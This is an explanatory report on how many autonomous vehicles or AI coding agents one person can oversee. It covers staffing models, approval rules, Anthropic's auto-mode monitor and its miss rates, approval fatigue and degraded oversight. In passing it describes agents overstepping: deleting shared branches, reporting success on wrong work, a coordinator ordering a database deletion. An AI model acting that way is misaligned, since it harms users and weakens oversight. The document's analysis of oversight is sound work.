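Whetten and colleagues then simulated how supervisors could use free time. In their model, a fully loaded supervisor returns to a robot only when its neglect time runs out, while one with time to spare can return earlier and keep the robot working well. The team did best when the supervisor had half their capacity free. Two people with five robots each also outperformed one person with ten, even after a 20% deduction for communication.

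The 50% figure depends on the model's assumptions, so it is not a staffing rule. The model leaves out errors and switching costs, and it assumes that extra attention never makes a robot perform worse. Real supervisors with spare time may interfere too much, as people in RESCU did when they had only two robots and kept redirecting them. Still, the simulation gives a reason other than coping with emergencies to stay below full capacity.

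### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Companies with driverless vehicles already use pools. In February and March 2026, seven of them answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about remote assistance, in which staff help a vehicle from a distance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared the work to that of a dispatcher who advises a human driver. Waymo's letter describes how its robotaxis get help:

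1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question, even if it could continue without an answer.
2. Software passes the question to a free assistant with the right training.
3. The assistant answers, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. The car accepts or rejects the advice. It stays in control throughout, and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives.
5. The assistant goes back to the pool and takes the next question, from any car.

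An assistant answers the car's question in seconds on average. Short, self-contained questions like this suit a pool of assistants because the person answering needs to know little about what the car did earlier. Helping a stuck search robot is much harder when the assistant has to understand the previous ten minutes of its activity.

The companies differ in what they let staff do:

| Company | What remote staff may do |
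|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own proposals |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths. A specialist team can also prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, which it has done only in training |
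| Tesla | Change the car's path or nudge it a short distance. As a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |

Except in Tesla's last resort, the vehicle's software does the driving and can reject an assistant's advice. The assistant's judgment still matters because the software does not catch every mistake. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. A car can reject a path with a cyclist in the way, but it is probably less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it could not settle itself.

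Waymo is the only one of the seven with a published staffing figure for its whole fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide and 3,000 vehicles as of 17 February 2026, or about one person for every 43 vehicles. The assistants only answer requests, so none of them watches 43 cars, and some of the vehicles will be charging or parked at any moment.

None of the companies disclosed how often staff step in, but Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on the average time staff spend helping per trip. With 70 people on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 staff hours a week, or about 106 seconds per trip across 400,000 weekly trips. That includes time spent waiting for requests.

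Other remote jobs are far from such ratios. *GURU* (2026) notes that US rules for small civil drones allow one person to fly only one at a time without a waiver. The display can make it easier to watch for hazards. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested people who monitored autonomous ground vehicles and drones. Haptic cues, which people feel on their skin, improved situation awareness compared with visual cues alone and did not raise workload.

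### How many people to have on duty

Suppose a company has 120 vehicles on the road. Each asks for help once every two hours on average, and each request takes 3 minutes to handle. The average demand is

load = requests per hour × hours per request = 60 × 0.05 = 3 people.

Three people would be enough if a request arrived exactly every minute and always took exactly 3 minutes. But requests cluster, and if they arrive independently at the same average rate, four or more come in 35% of 3-minute periods and six or more in 8%. Supervisors can't use quiet minutes to get ahead, because they can't answer a request before it arrives.

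Call centres use the Erlang C formula to calculate the effect. With a load of *a* and *c* people on duty,

chance of waiting = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a),

average wait = chance of waiting × handling time / (c − a).

It assumes random arrivals, varied handling times and staff who can all help any vehicle. For the 120 vehicles, it gives:

| People on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
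|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | Nearly all | Keeps growing | Nearly all |
| 4 | 75% | 51% | 92 seconds | 37% |
| 5 | 60% | 24% | 21 seconds | 12% |
| 6 | 50% | 10% | 6 seconds | 4% |

To answer nearly every vehicle within a minute, a company needs six people, twice as many as the average demand would occupy. If each of the six had a fixed group of 20 vehicles instead of sharing all 120, the average wait would be 3 minutes.

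Even a person who has little to do can be busy when a robot needs help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from tests with a single robot, that one person helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. At 30.8%, if requests came at random, the person would already be helping another robot when about a quarter of them arrived.

Larger pools need proportionally less spare staff. With 1,200 vehicles, an average of 30 people are needed at once, and having 36 on duty would keep the average wait at about 6 seconds. Each person would then cover 33 of the same vehicles instead of 20, so a small company can't copy a large one's ratio. But the 36 people would be busy 83% of the time, and keeping them below the 70% limit takes 43 people. Staffing for a large pool therefore depends on how much work people can handle rather than on the wait.

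The people on duty also need breaks. At May Mobility, assistants take 10 minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch, which leaves 6 hours 55 minutes of active work in a shift. If each person worked five such shifts a week, a company would need about 30 people to keep six at their screens day and night, before allowing for holidays or illness.

These inputs need regular updating. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% in 2026. As the software gets better at handling common problems, requests become rarer, but the remaining ones may take longer.

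### When every vehicle asks at once

The formula fails when one event causes many requests. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and some of the delays added to congestion.

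At least three Waymo vehicles got in the way of emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline for first responders. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

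In the staffing example, suppose a power cut triples requests to 180 an hour for half an hour. Six people can handle 120 an hour, so 30 requests are waiting by the end, and the newest will wait 15 minutes. Clearing the backlog takes another half hour after demand returns to normal. Preventing the backlog would have required keeping more than nine people on duty every day for a rare event.

Reducing the demand is usually more practical. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can take robotaxis out of service, call in more staff or transfer sessions to another centre. During the power cut, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company then began an update to give the cars more information about regional outages. A designer can also let one answer apply to many vehicles, so that once a supervisor confirms that the lights are out across a district,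 forty cars do not need to send separate requests.

Some problems need one person in charge even if a pool of supervisors handles everything else. In San Francisco, robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that staff may have to free certain cars before others. Assistants who each take the next car in the queue can't easily plan that order. Waymo already gives crashes, contact with the police and towing to a separate team of senior staff. A blocked street could be handled the same way, with one supervisor taking over all the cars in it until they are moving again.

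## How much attention AI software agents take from the people who direct them

AI software agents are programs built on language models that carry out whole tasks, such as fixing a bug or checking a contract, by reading files and running other programs. When a coding agent stops, the person who started it may have to check several hundred lines of changed code before giving a useful answer, whereas a remote assistant can usually answer a driverless car's question in seconds.

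Suppose a developer is directing four AI agents. One is fixing a login fault, one is replacing an outdated library and two are writing tests. As with robots, the developer has to notice when an agent has stopped, remember its task, judge the result and write the next instruction. Writing the instruction is probably a minor part of the work here too.

Directing AI software agents is already a large part of some people's work. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

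### Where software agents differ from robots

To add a robot to the team in the mine, somebody has to buy it, charge it and carry it to the entrance, and Team CoSTAR needed about 60 tasks to deploy four. Starting a software agent takes only a sentence or two, and some agents start subagents of their own. The size of a team of software agents therefore depends mostly on the supervisor's restraint. People in the RESCU maze sent in too many robots even though they lost a point for each robot lost, and a developer who can start a tenth agent with almost no effort has less reason to hold back.

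Failures are also harder to see in software agents than in robots. A stuck robot appears on a screen as a dot that doesn't move, but a coding agent that has misunderstood its task can finish on time, report success and deliver code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. In a list of finished tasks, it looks the same as an agent that did the job properly, and an alarm for stopped agents doesn't help because both have stopped.

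Someone has to read the output to tell them apart, and that reading takes up much of the interaction time. One camera picture was enough to show that robot 2 would fit through the gap, but there is often no equivalent for a change spread over twenty files.

Waiting is less of a problem for software agents than for robots, which use up battery and mission time while they wait. A coding agent can usually resume the next morning where it left off, but by then the developer has forgotten some of what it was doing and why.

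The time that agents work alone varies widely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code's median stretch of work without human intervention was about 45 seconds, which hardly gives the person directing it time to start on another agent. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025.

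People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, much like people who supervise robots.

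### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied a whole company that works this way. They combined employment records, logs of AI use, surveys, calendars, internal messages and hiring decisions with 17 interviews.

Anthropic is an unusual workplace, and it was studying its own product. Two of the four researchers are economists at the company, which had tripled in size within a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*. In an earlier study, Anthropic acknowledged that its engineers get early access to the latest tools. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. The results reflect very heavy use, and other companies may never work this way.

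By August 2026, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every employee hour. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one. (Agent hours had already overtaken human hours in March, but Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* makes clear that the March total also included autonomous agents.)

The six-to-one ratio compares agents' running time with people's working hours, so it should not be read as a fan-out of six. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each person, added up the running time of all agents and subagents, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. The ratio therefore means 240 agent hours per person per week. On average, six agents would be running at any moment if they ran only during working hours, or 1.4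 if they ran day and night. The total also includes subagents that the employee may never have dealt with directly.

The researchers also estimated how long it would take staff to read everything their agents wrote:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Sales | 35 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

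Reading all the agents' output would take non-technical staff as a whole about half the working week. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the output.

Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words per minute. At that speed, 424 hours is about 6.4 million words. Much of this is probably working notes and discarded drafts that nobody needs to read. However, that speed is for ordinary prose, and checking code or a contract takes longer. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how long proper review would take, but they show that engineers have to leave most of the output unread and decide which parts to check.

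Wilmers and colleagues call the work of managing agents meta-work. It includes writing instructions, building tools to track agents, coordinating them and reviewing their results. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%. Some employees had set up agents to sort other agents' requests or check their work.

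These are shares of sessions with Claude, so they don't mean people spent a fifth of their week on meta-work. Some of the increase may also be temporary, because building a dashboard takes effort once and can save attention for months.

The agents did little to help their supervisors decide which one to deal with first. One engineer complained that minor and serious problems sound equally urgent, whether an agent needs its "juice box opened" or has sliced its finger. Hochstein connects this to an argument Gary Klein and other researchers made more than twenty years ago, that an automated teammate needs to keep track of what people are doing and what they intend. Otherwise, it can't judge when a question is worth an interruption. When all the requests seem equally urgent, the supervisor is more likely to choose between them arbitrarily.

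### Why agents spend so much time waiting

Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. They may well be right, but the 80% overstates the problem because it measures waiting by the clock. Very different situations can produce the same figure:

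- An agent works for 3 minutes, and the developer spends the next 12 minutes reading the result and writing a reply. The agent had the developer's full attention the whole time.
- An agent finishes after 7 minutes, while the developer is in a meeting for another 28.
- A developer leaves ten sessions open but only has useful work for two of them at a time.
- An agent works for 5 minutes and then waits for 20 because the developer is busy with other agents.

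Only the last of these is a queue for the supervisor's attention. In the first, the 12 minutes are interaction time, which the fan-out formula already includes. Meetings probably account for some of the waiting at Anthropic, since the median employee spent 20% more time in them than a year earlier. If the researchers excluded waits of over 30 minutes here too, as they did when counting agent hours, the figure would leave out overnight waits but still include many waits during short meetings.

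Telling these cases apart takes a record of what the person was doing during each wait, as in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

How much an agent's waiting matters also depends on whether anyone needs its work sooner. An idle robot in the mine delays the search for survivors, but an idle coding agent does little harm. Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Starting more agents than anyone can attend to would raise the waiting percentage without delaying important work.

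More agent activity doesn't bring a proportional increase in finished products either. Diario TI describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 500,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Successive generations of AI coding tools were associated with a 240% increase in commits (saved changes to code), but only an 80% increase in projects and a 30% increase in released versions. The developers chose whether to use the tools, so matching users with similar developers may not have removed every difference between the groups. Still, the gap suggests that something other than writing code limits releases. It could be human review, testing, or deciding what to build. If it is testing or deciding what to build, answering agents faster would mostly produce more commits.

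### Mental fatigue from overseeing AI

The Anthropic figures measure how much there is to attend to, but not how this affects people. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) studied the effects in a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies, reported in the Harvard Business Review article *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. Most of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG).

In a survey, 14% of people who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). They described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

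Because the question uses the word "ever", the 14% includes people who had one bad afternoon as well as people who are exhausted every day, so it is not the share who are suffering at any given time. The question also specifies AI as the cause, so tired respondents had to judge whether AI or the rest of their job was responsible.

People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk of fatigue. This fits the robot studies, in which keeping track of the agents took more effort than commanding them. Mindful Leader's *Spring 2026 Research Roundup* (2026) goes further and attributes the fatigue to monitoring AI, "not using it". BCG's own summary is more cautious and mentions both excessive use and constant monitoring.

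The survey also found that productivity fell when people used many tools at once. *AI Brain Fry*, a newsletter article, puts the start of the decline at three or more tools, though accounts differ on whether the third one still helps. The article uses this result to warn engineers against running five or ten agents, but the result is about tools, so it doesn't set a limit of three agents. A developer might direct ten agents in one tool, while someone using a chatbot, a transcription program and an image generator might not supervise any.

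The differences between occupations aren't clear evidence that agents cause this fatigue either. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* puts the share reporting it at 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources, 18% in software development, 16% in IT and about 9% in management. If the number of agents were the main cause, software developers would probably have the highest share, because coding accounted for nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic measured on its programming interface. Marketing staff may use more separate tools, or the difference may be due to chance. If the sample included 100 AI users from each occupation, the margin of error for the 26% would be about nine percentage points.

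Bedard and colleagues also found that people who handed routine work to AI reported less burnout. Burnout is a lasting exhaustion with one's job, whereas the fatigue in this survey is a strain on attention, so a person could have less burnout and more fatigue. An accountant might be glad to stop copying figures from invoices but still end the day worn out from checking six agents' work.

These results cannot establish cause and effect, because the survey asked each person only once. Overseeing many agents may tire people, but people who already have too much work may also start more agents. Julie Bedard told Axios that the team had seen the problem in people known as high performers, who may have had heavy workloads before they used AI. Anyone who gave up AI because of the strain would be missing from the 14%. Workers with this fatigue also reported more errors, but the number they report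 depends partly on how many they notice and remember. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, presents AI as making workers more exhausted and not more productive, which is a stronger claim than such data can support.

A better test would have the same people direct different numbers of agents, measure their errors directly and ask them to rate their workload each time, as the robot experiments did. Wilmers and colleagues followed employees over time and found that output rose after they adopted AI tools, but output could rise whether strain increased or decreased.

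### How skipping review raises the number of agents

Suppose a coding agent works for 30 minutes on a change. The developer then needs 1 minute to remember what the task was, 12 minutes on average to check the change and get any mistakes corrected, and 2 minutes to assign the next task. With 15 minutes of interaction time, the neglect-time formula gives 30 / 15 + 1 = 3 agents. (Three would keep the developer busy all the time, so the 70% limit allows only two.)

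If the developer accepts every change unread, interaction time drops to 3 minutes and the formula gives 30 / 3 + 1 = 11 agents, even though the agents are no better than before. Without review, the developer also can't tell when an agent's neglect time has really ended. For example, an agent that misreads its task in the fifth minute still runs for the full 30.

The mistakes also take up attention later. Suppose each one that gets through takes an hour to track down and repair. Adding the average repair time to the interaction time gives a more realistic estimate:

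| How the developer works | Minutes of attention per change | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every change | 15 | 3 |
| Checks nothing, ignoring later repairs | 3 | 11 |
| Checks nothing, 1 change in 20 has a mistake | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 |
| Checks nothing, 1 change in 5 has a mistake | 3 + 12 = 15 | 3 |
| Checks nothing, 2 changes in 5 have a mistake | 3 + 24 = 27 | 2.1 |

Skipping review saves attention only if

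chance of a mistake × time to repair it later < time to review the change.

In this example, checking every change line by line takes as much time as it saves when one change in five has a mistake. It may not be worth checking agents this closely if they rarely make mistakes or their mistakes are quick to fix. But the calculation includes only the developer's time, not the harm from mistakes that nobody can undo, such as leaking customers' data.

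A short trial can easily leave out the time needed for repairs. In one hour, a developer who checks nothing can deal with 20 changes from 11 agents. If four of those changes contain mistakes that take four hours in total to repair, the 20 changes take five hours. That is four changes an hour, the same rate as a developer who directs three agents and checks everything. In a trial that measured only the first hour, the developer who checks nothing would seem to manage 11 agents and produce five times as much as the one who checks everything.

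Longer runs help less than they do with robots. If a robot could run for 60 minutes instead of 30 and still needed 15 minutes of attention, the estimate would rise from 3 to 5. But a software agent that works twice as long may produce twice as much to read. In the example, each minute of agent work takes 0.4 minutes to review, so a 60-minute run needs 24 minutes of review plus the other 3, which gives 60 / 27 + 1 = 3.2 agents. With four-hour runs, the estimate is still only 3.4. In general,

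fan-out = run time / (fixed time + review rate × run time) + 1,

which can never exceed 1 / review rate + 1, or 3.5 agents here.

To direct more agents without accepting more mistakes, the developer has to spend less time checking each minute of an agent's work. Automated tests or a second agent might do some of the checking. If they cut the review from 12 minutes to 4, the formula gives 30 / 7 + 1 = 5.3 agents. This is a gain only if the tests or the second agent catch the mistakes the developer would have found in the other 8 minutes.

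Wilmers and colleagues compared the quality of agents' code with that of human-written code by measuring how often people later deleted it, removed it because of bugs or reversed the change. Financial Express reports that they found no significant difference. Much of the code had presumably been through the company's usual checks, so the comparison can't show what would happen without them. It also misses mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

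A developer can also divide their attention unevenly. With the four agents described at the beginning, they might read only a sample of the new tests but every line of the login fix, because a mistake in the fix could let strangers into customers' accounts.

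## Deciding when AI software agents should stop and ask

Reading every line of the login fix catches mistakes in the code, but it happens too late to stop the agent from deleting records from a shared database while it works. Many coding agents therefore stop before certain actions and show an approval request, which describes the action so the person can allow or refuse it. Each request takes the developer's attention away from the other three agents, so the designer has to decide which actions should require one.

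### Sorting the actions

Approval rules have to settle which actions always wait for a person, which ones the agent reports afterwards and which ones it takes without telling anyone. For the four coding agents, they might look like this:

| Rule | Actions |
|---|---|
| Always wait for a person | Deleting shared data, releasing code to customers, sending files outside the company |
| Go ahead and report afterwards | Editing the project's files, installing a library that the project already lists |
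| Go ahead without a report | Reading and searching the project's files |

Whether an agent should stop and ask depends on whether someone can undo the action, whether it affects other people and whether the developer asked for it. The last is often hard to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

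Auto mode is a useful example of such rules in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as an option, and the company made it the default for most subscribers in August. It works in this order:

1. The agent reads and searches files freely.
2. It also edits files inside the project freely, because the developer can review and reverse those edits later.
3. An automated check, which is itself a language model, judges everything else, such as system commands and web requests. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower second look decides whether to block it.
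4. If the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and turns to the person.

The check receives the person's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, it mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In the missed cases, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

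At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that does nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions, so very long runs may need a limit that resets.

The remaining choice is how to group requests. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users wanted coding agents to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened. An agent could report the whole library replacement at once, with all its edits and the test results. But if the replacement also requires a change to a shared database, the agent needs to ask about that change separately before making it, because the developer could easily miss it in a list of 40 harmless edits.

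### What an interruption is worth

Suppose each request costs the developer one minute, including the time to get back to what they were doing. The test for skipping a review works here too, once it includes the chance that the developer notices the mistake. Asking saves time overall if

chance that the action is wrong × chance that the developer notices × time to repair the damage > time the request takes.

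If the developer notices every mistake, three kinds of action might compare as follows:

| Action | Chance it is wrong | Time to repair | Average saving per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a project file | 1 in 50 | 10 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| Changing a shared database | 1 in 200 | 40 hours | 12 minutes |
| Deleting customers' records | 1 in 200 | 400 hours | 120 minutes |

Asking about file edits wastes time, even though those edits go wrong most often, but the other two requests save much more time than they take. The calculation again leaves out irreversible harm and the time the agent spends waiting for an answer.

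The weak point is the assumption that the developer notices every mistake.

### How carefully people approve

Approval fatigue means that people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

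In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

People caught only six of the 116 commands the check let through, so having them review every command as well would have helped very little. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers may do better with their own code. Anthropic also has an interest in showing its product beats manual approval. Still, the gap is too large for these objections to explain easily.

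A request about the shared database saves 2 minutes on average if the developer catches 17% of mistakes, but only 0.6 minutes at 5%, which is less than the minute it takes. Fifty pointless requests about file edits can therefore make a database request take more time than it saves.

People who get too many requests also find ways to avoid them. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands skip approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever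 the script contains. Because all the reports are of damage, they can't show how often automatic approval causes it.

People may also review finished code less carefully over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so a general rise in leniency does not explain the result.

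Yu and colleagues think habit explains why reviewers approved more better than well-earned trust does, mainly because the people who approved more also commented less. But people usually have less to say about a change they approve than about one they want fixed. The agents also received updates during the study, and nobody measured their code quality, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more.

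People seem to review plans and results more carefully than individual actions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its permission requests, though they may often have rejected plans just to improve them. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, found that developers plan before an agent starts and check what it produces. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that those who reviewed code carefully were not necessarily careful when approving actions.

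Agents can ask most of their questions at the planning stage. But a plan to replace a software library, for example, won't mention every command the agent will run, so dangerous commands still need a separate check.

Rules that users write themselves are not reliable either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants' own rules stopped fewer unauthorised actions than either approving each action themselves or using an automated reviewer.

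A sandbox limits the files and websites an agent can reach, so the agent can run many commands without asking for approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer approval requests when commands inside a sandbox needed no approval. This works only if someone has set the limits correctly.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

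Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think the problem goes deeper than too many requests. They argue that current agent designs weaken the people who oversee them, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can test everything a flexible agent might do, and finished work doesn't reveal every mistake. Someone therefore has to watch while the agent works.
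2. This person is also trying to get their own job done. They have to judge each action as an expert and follow the agent's plan, from text that appears faster than they can read it.
3. As Bainbridge argued about process plants, people who leave the work to a machine lose the attention and skill they need to judge it.
4. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next agents. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour agents that sound confident, which makes careful review even less likely.

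The second step has good support, and Anthropic's experiment shows how quickly attention can fall. The evidence for lost skill is weaker, because much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or from people's own reports. Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step as a possible effect.

They also reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because agents take actions that people have to authorise, whereas search engines give people results to evaluate. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. If so, findings about today's supervisors could also soon be out of date.

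Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting what agents may do without approval, grouping related work for review, and having people write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them work regularly without AI, and avoid rewarding them for sheer output. They can also plant known errors to see whether people catch them, and give those who miss them a rest or more training. Several of these measures add to the workload they are meant to reduce, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

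A different reply is that frequent early review teaches people what an agent does. The experienced Claude Code users who interrupt more often do so when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. To notice that, they must have learned what is usual. Approving commands without reading them would not teach them much, so the benefit probably comes from reading plans and comparing them with what the agent did. This would justify close review of an agent's first few runs on a new kind of task, and fewer requests for approval after that.

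### What ParallelPilot improved

Developers can also lose this knowledge when a tool does the tracking for them. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who ran several coding agents at once, most often three. Some had missed agents' questions or forgotten what they had told an agent to do. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, then built a tool with three parts:

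- A planner works out which tasks depend on one another or change the same file, and suggests which agent should do what.
- A logger records each agent's work and summarises it at different levels of detail.
- A dashboard shows which agents are running, finished or waiting, and displays any question that needs an answer.

Sixteen developers tried to complete six small coding tasks in 20 minutes, once with ParallelPilot and once with their choice of ordinary methods. Half used ParallelPilot first. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at it.

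| Average | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they expected to supervise comfortably in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed them (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
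| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The predicted increase from 2.56 to 4.00 is in the number of agents, not in a comfort rating, and nobody tested it.

ParallelPilot helped most with noticing which agent needed attention, which people supervising robots were worst at. It did not make people better at deciding what to do next. The developers in the study didn't have to review code or merge changes, so it left out much of the work that limits how many agents a person can direct. Someone who has to check every change might gain far less from ParallelPilot.

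Two participants said that switching between agents by hand had refreshed their memory of what each agent was doing. Another said they were "not thinking as hard" with the tool. These comments come from a few people after a short test, but they support the idea that people learn something useful from some tedious tracking. Long and colleagues recommend giving developers an easy way to get from the summary back to the code and the decisions behind it.

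### Errors a coordinating agent can hide

ParallelPilot leaves the developer in direct contact with each agent. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a system that puts a coordinating agent between the developer and the other agents, partly because directing every agent separately takes more effort as their number grows.

In Zhou's example, someone plans a trip to San Francisco. The coordinating agent turns the request into goals, such as a flight, a hotel and an itinerary, which the person can correct before work starts. The coordinating agent then assigns each goal to a specialised agent. A verifier checks the results against conditions that the system wrote when it interpreted the request. If the flight clashes with an evening show, the system pauses the affected work, shows the conflict and suggests repairs. The person sees progress towards the goals, and sees the individual tasks only on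 request.

This should save a lot of attention, but Zhou has not yet tested it with users. It can also hide several kinds of error. If the coordinating agent misunderstands a goal and the person misses the mistake, the verifier's conditions will probably contain the same misunderstanding, so the wrong result will pass every check. An agent can also reach a goal in an unacceptable way, for example by sharing private data, and the main display would show only the success.

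The verifier's overall score can mislead too:

score = share of essential conditions met + λ × share of optional conditions met,

where λ is the weight of the optional conditions. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a plan has four essential conditions. Meeting three of them and every optional one gives 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. Meeting all four essential conditions and no optional ones gives only 1. The plan that fails an essential condition gets the higher score, so the display should always show the verifier's separate yes-or-no result as well.

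A coordinating agent can also make it unclear who authorised an action. Anthropic points out that the agents below it receive its instructions as if they came from the user. If the coordinating agent decides on its own to delete a database, the agent that carries out the deletion receives what looks like a user's instruction. Auto mode therefore checks tasks when one agent passes them to another, and again when the work comes back.

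### When to take back control

Approval rules deal with one action at a time, but several small mistakes in a row may be a reason to take over the whole task. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this decision for a single project that can run in two modes. In autonomous mode, the agent chooses the actions, with only a small automatic safeguard. In human-directed mode, a person chooses them with the agent's help and decides how much effort to spend on checking.

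The model assumes that mistakes lead to more mistakes. For example, an agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, and the result of that edit then misleads it again. A simplified version of the formula is

expected mistakes per hour = baseline + (1 − checking effort) × lasting effect of recent mistakes,

where checking effort runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the baseline is 0.2 per hour, and each mistake adds 0.6, an effect that halves every hour. Right after three mistakes in quick succession, the agent would make 2 mistakes per hour without checking, or 1.1 with a checking effort of 0.5. After three quiet hours without checking, the rate would be down to about 0.4.

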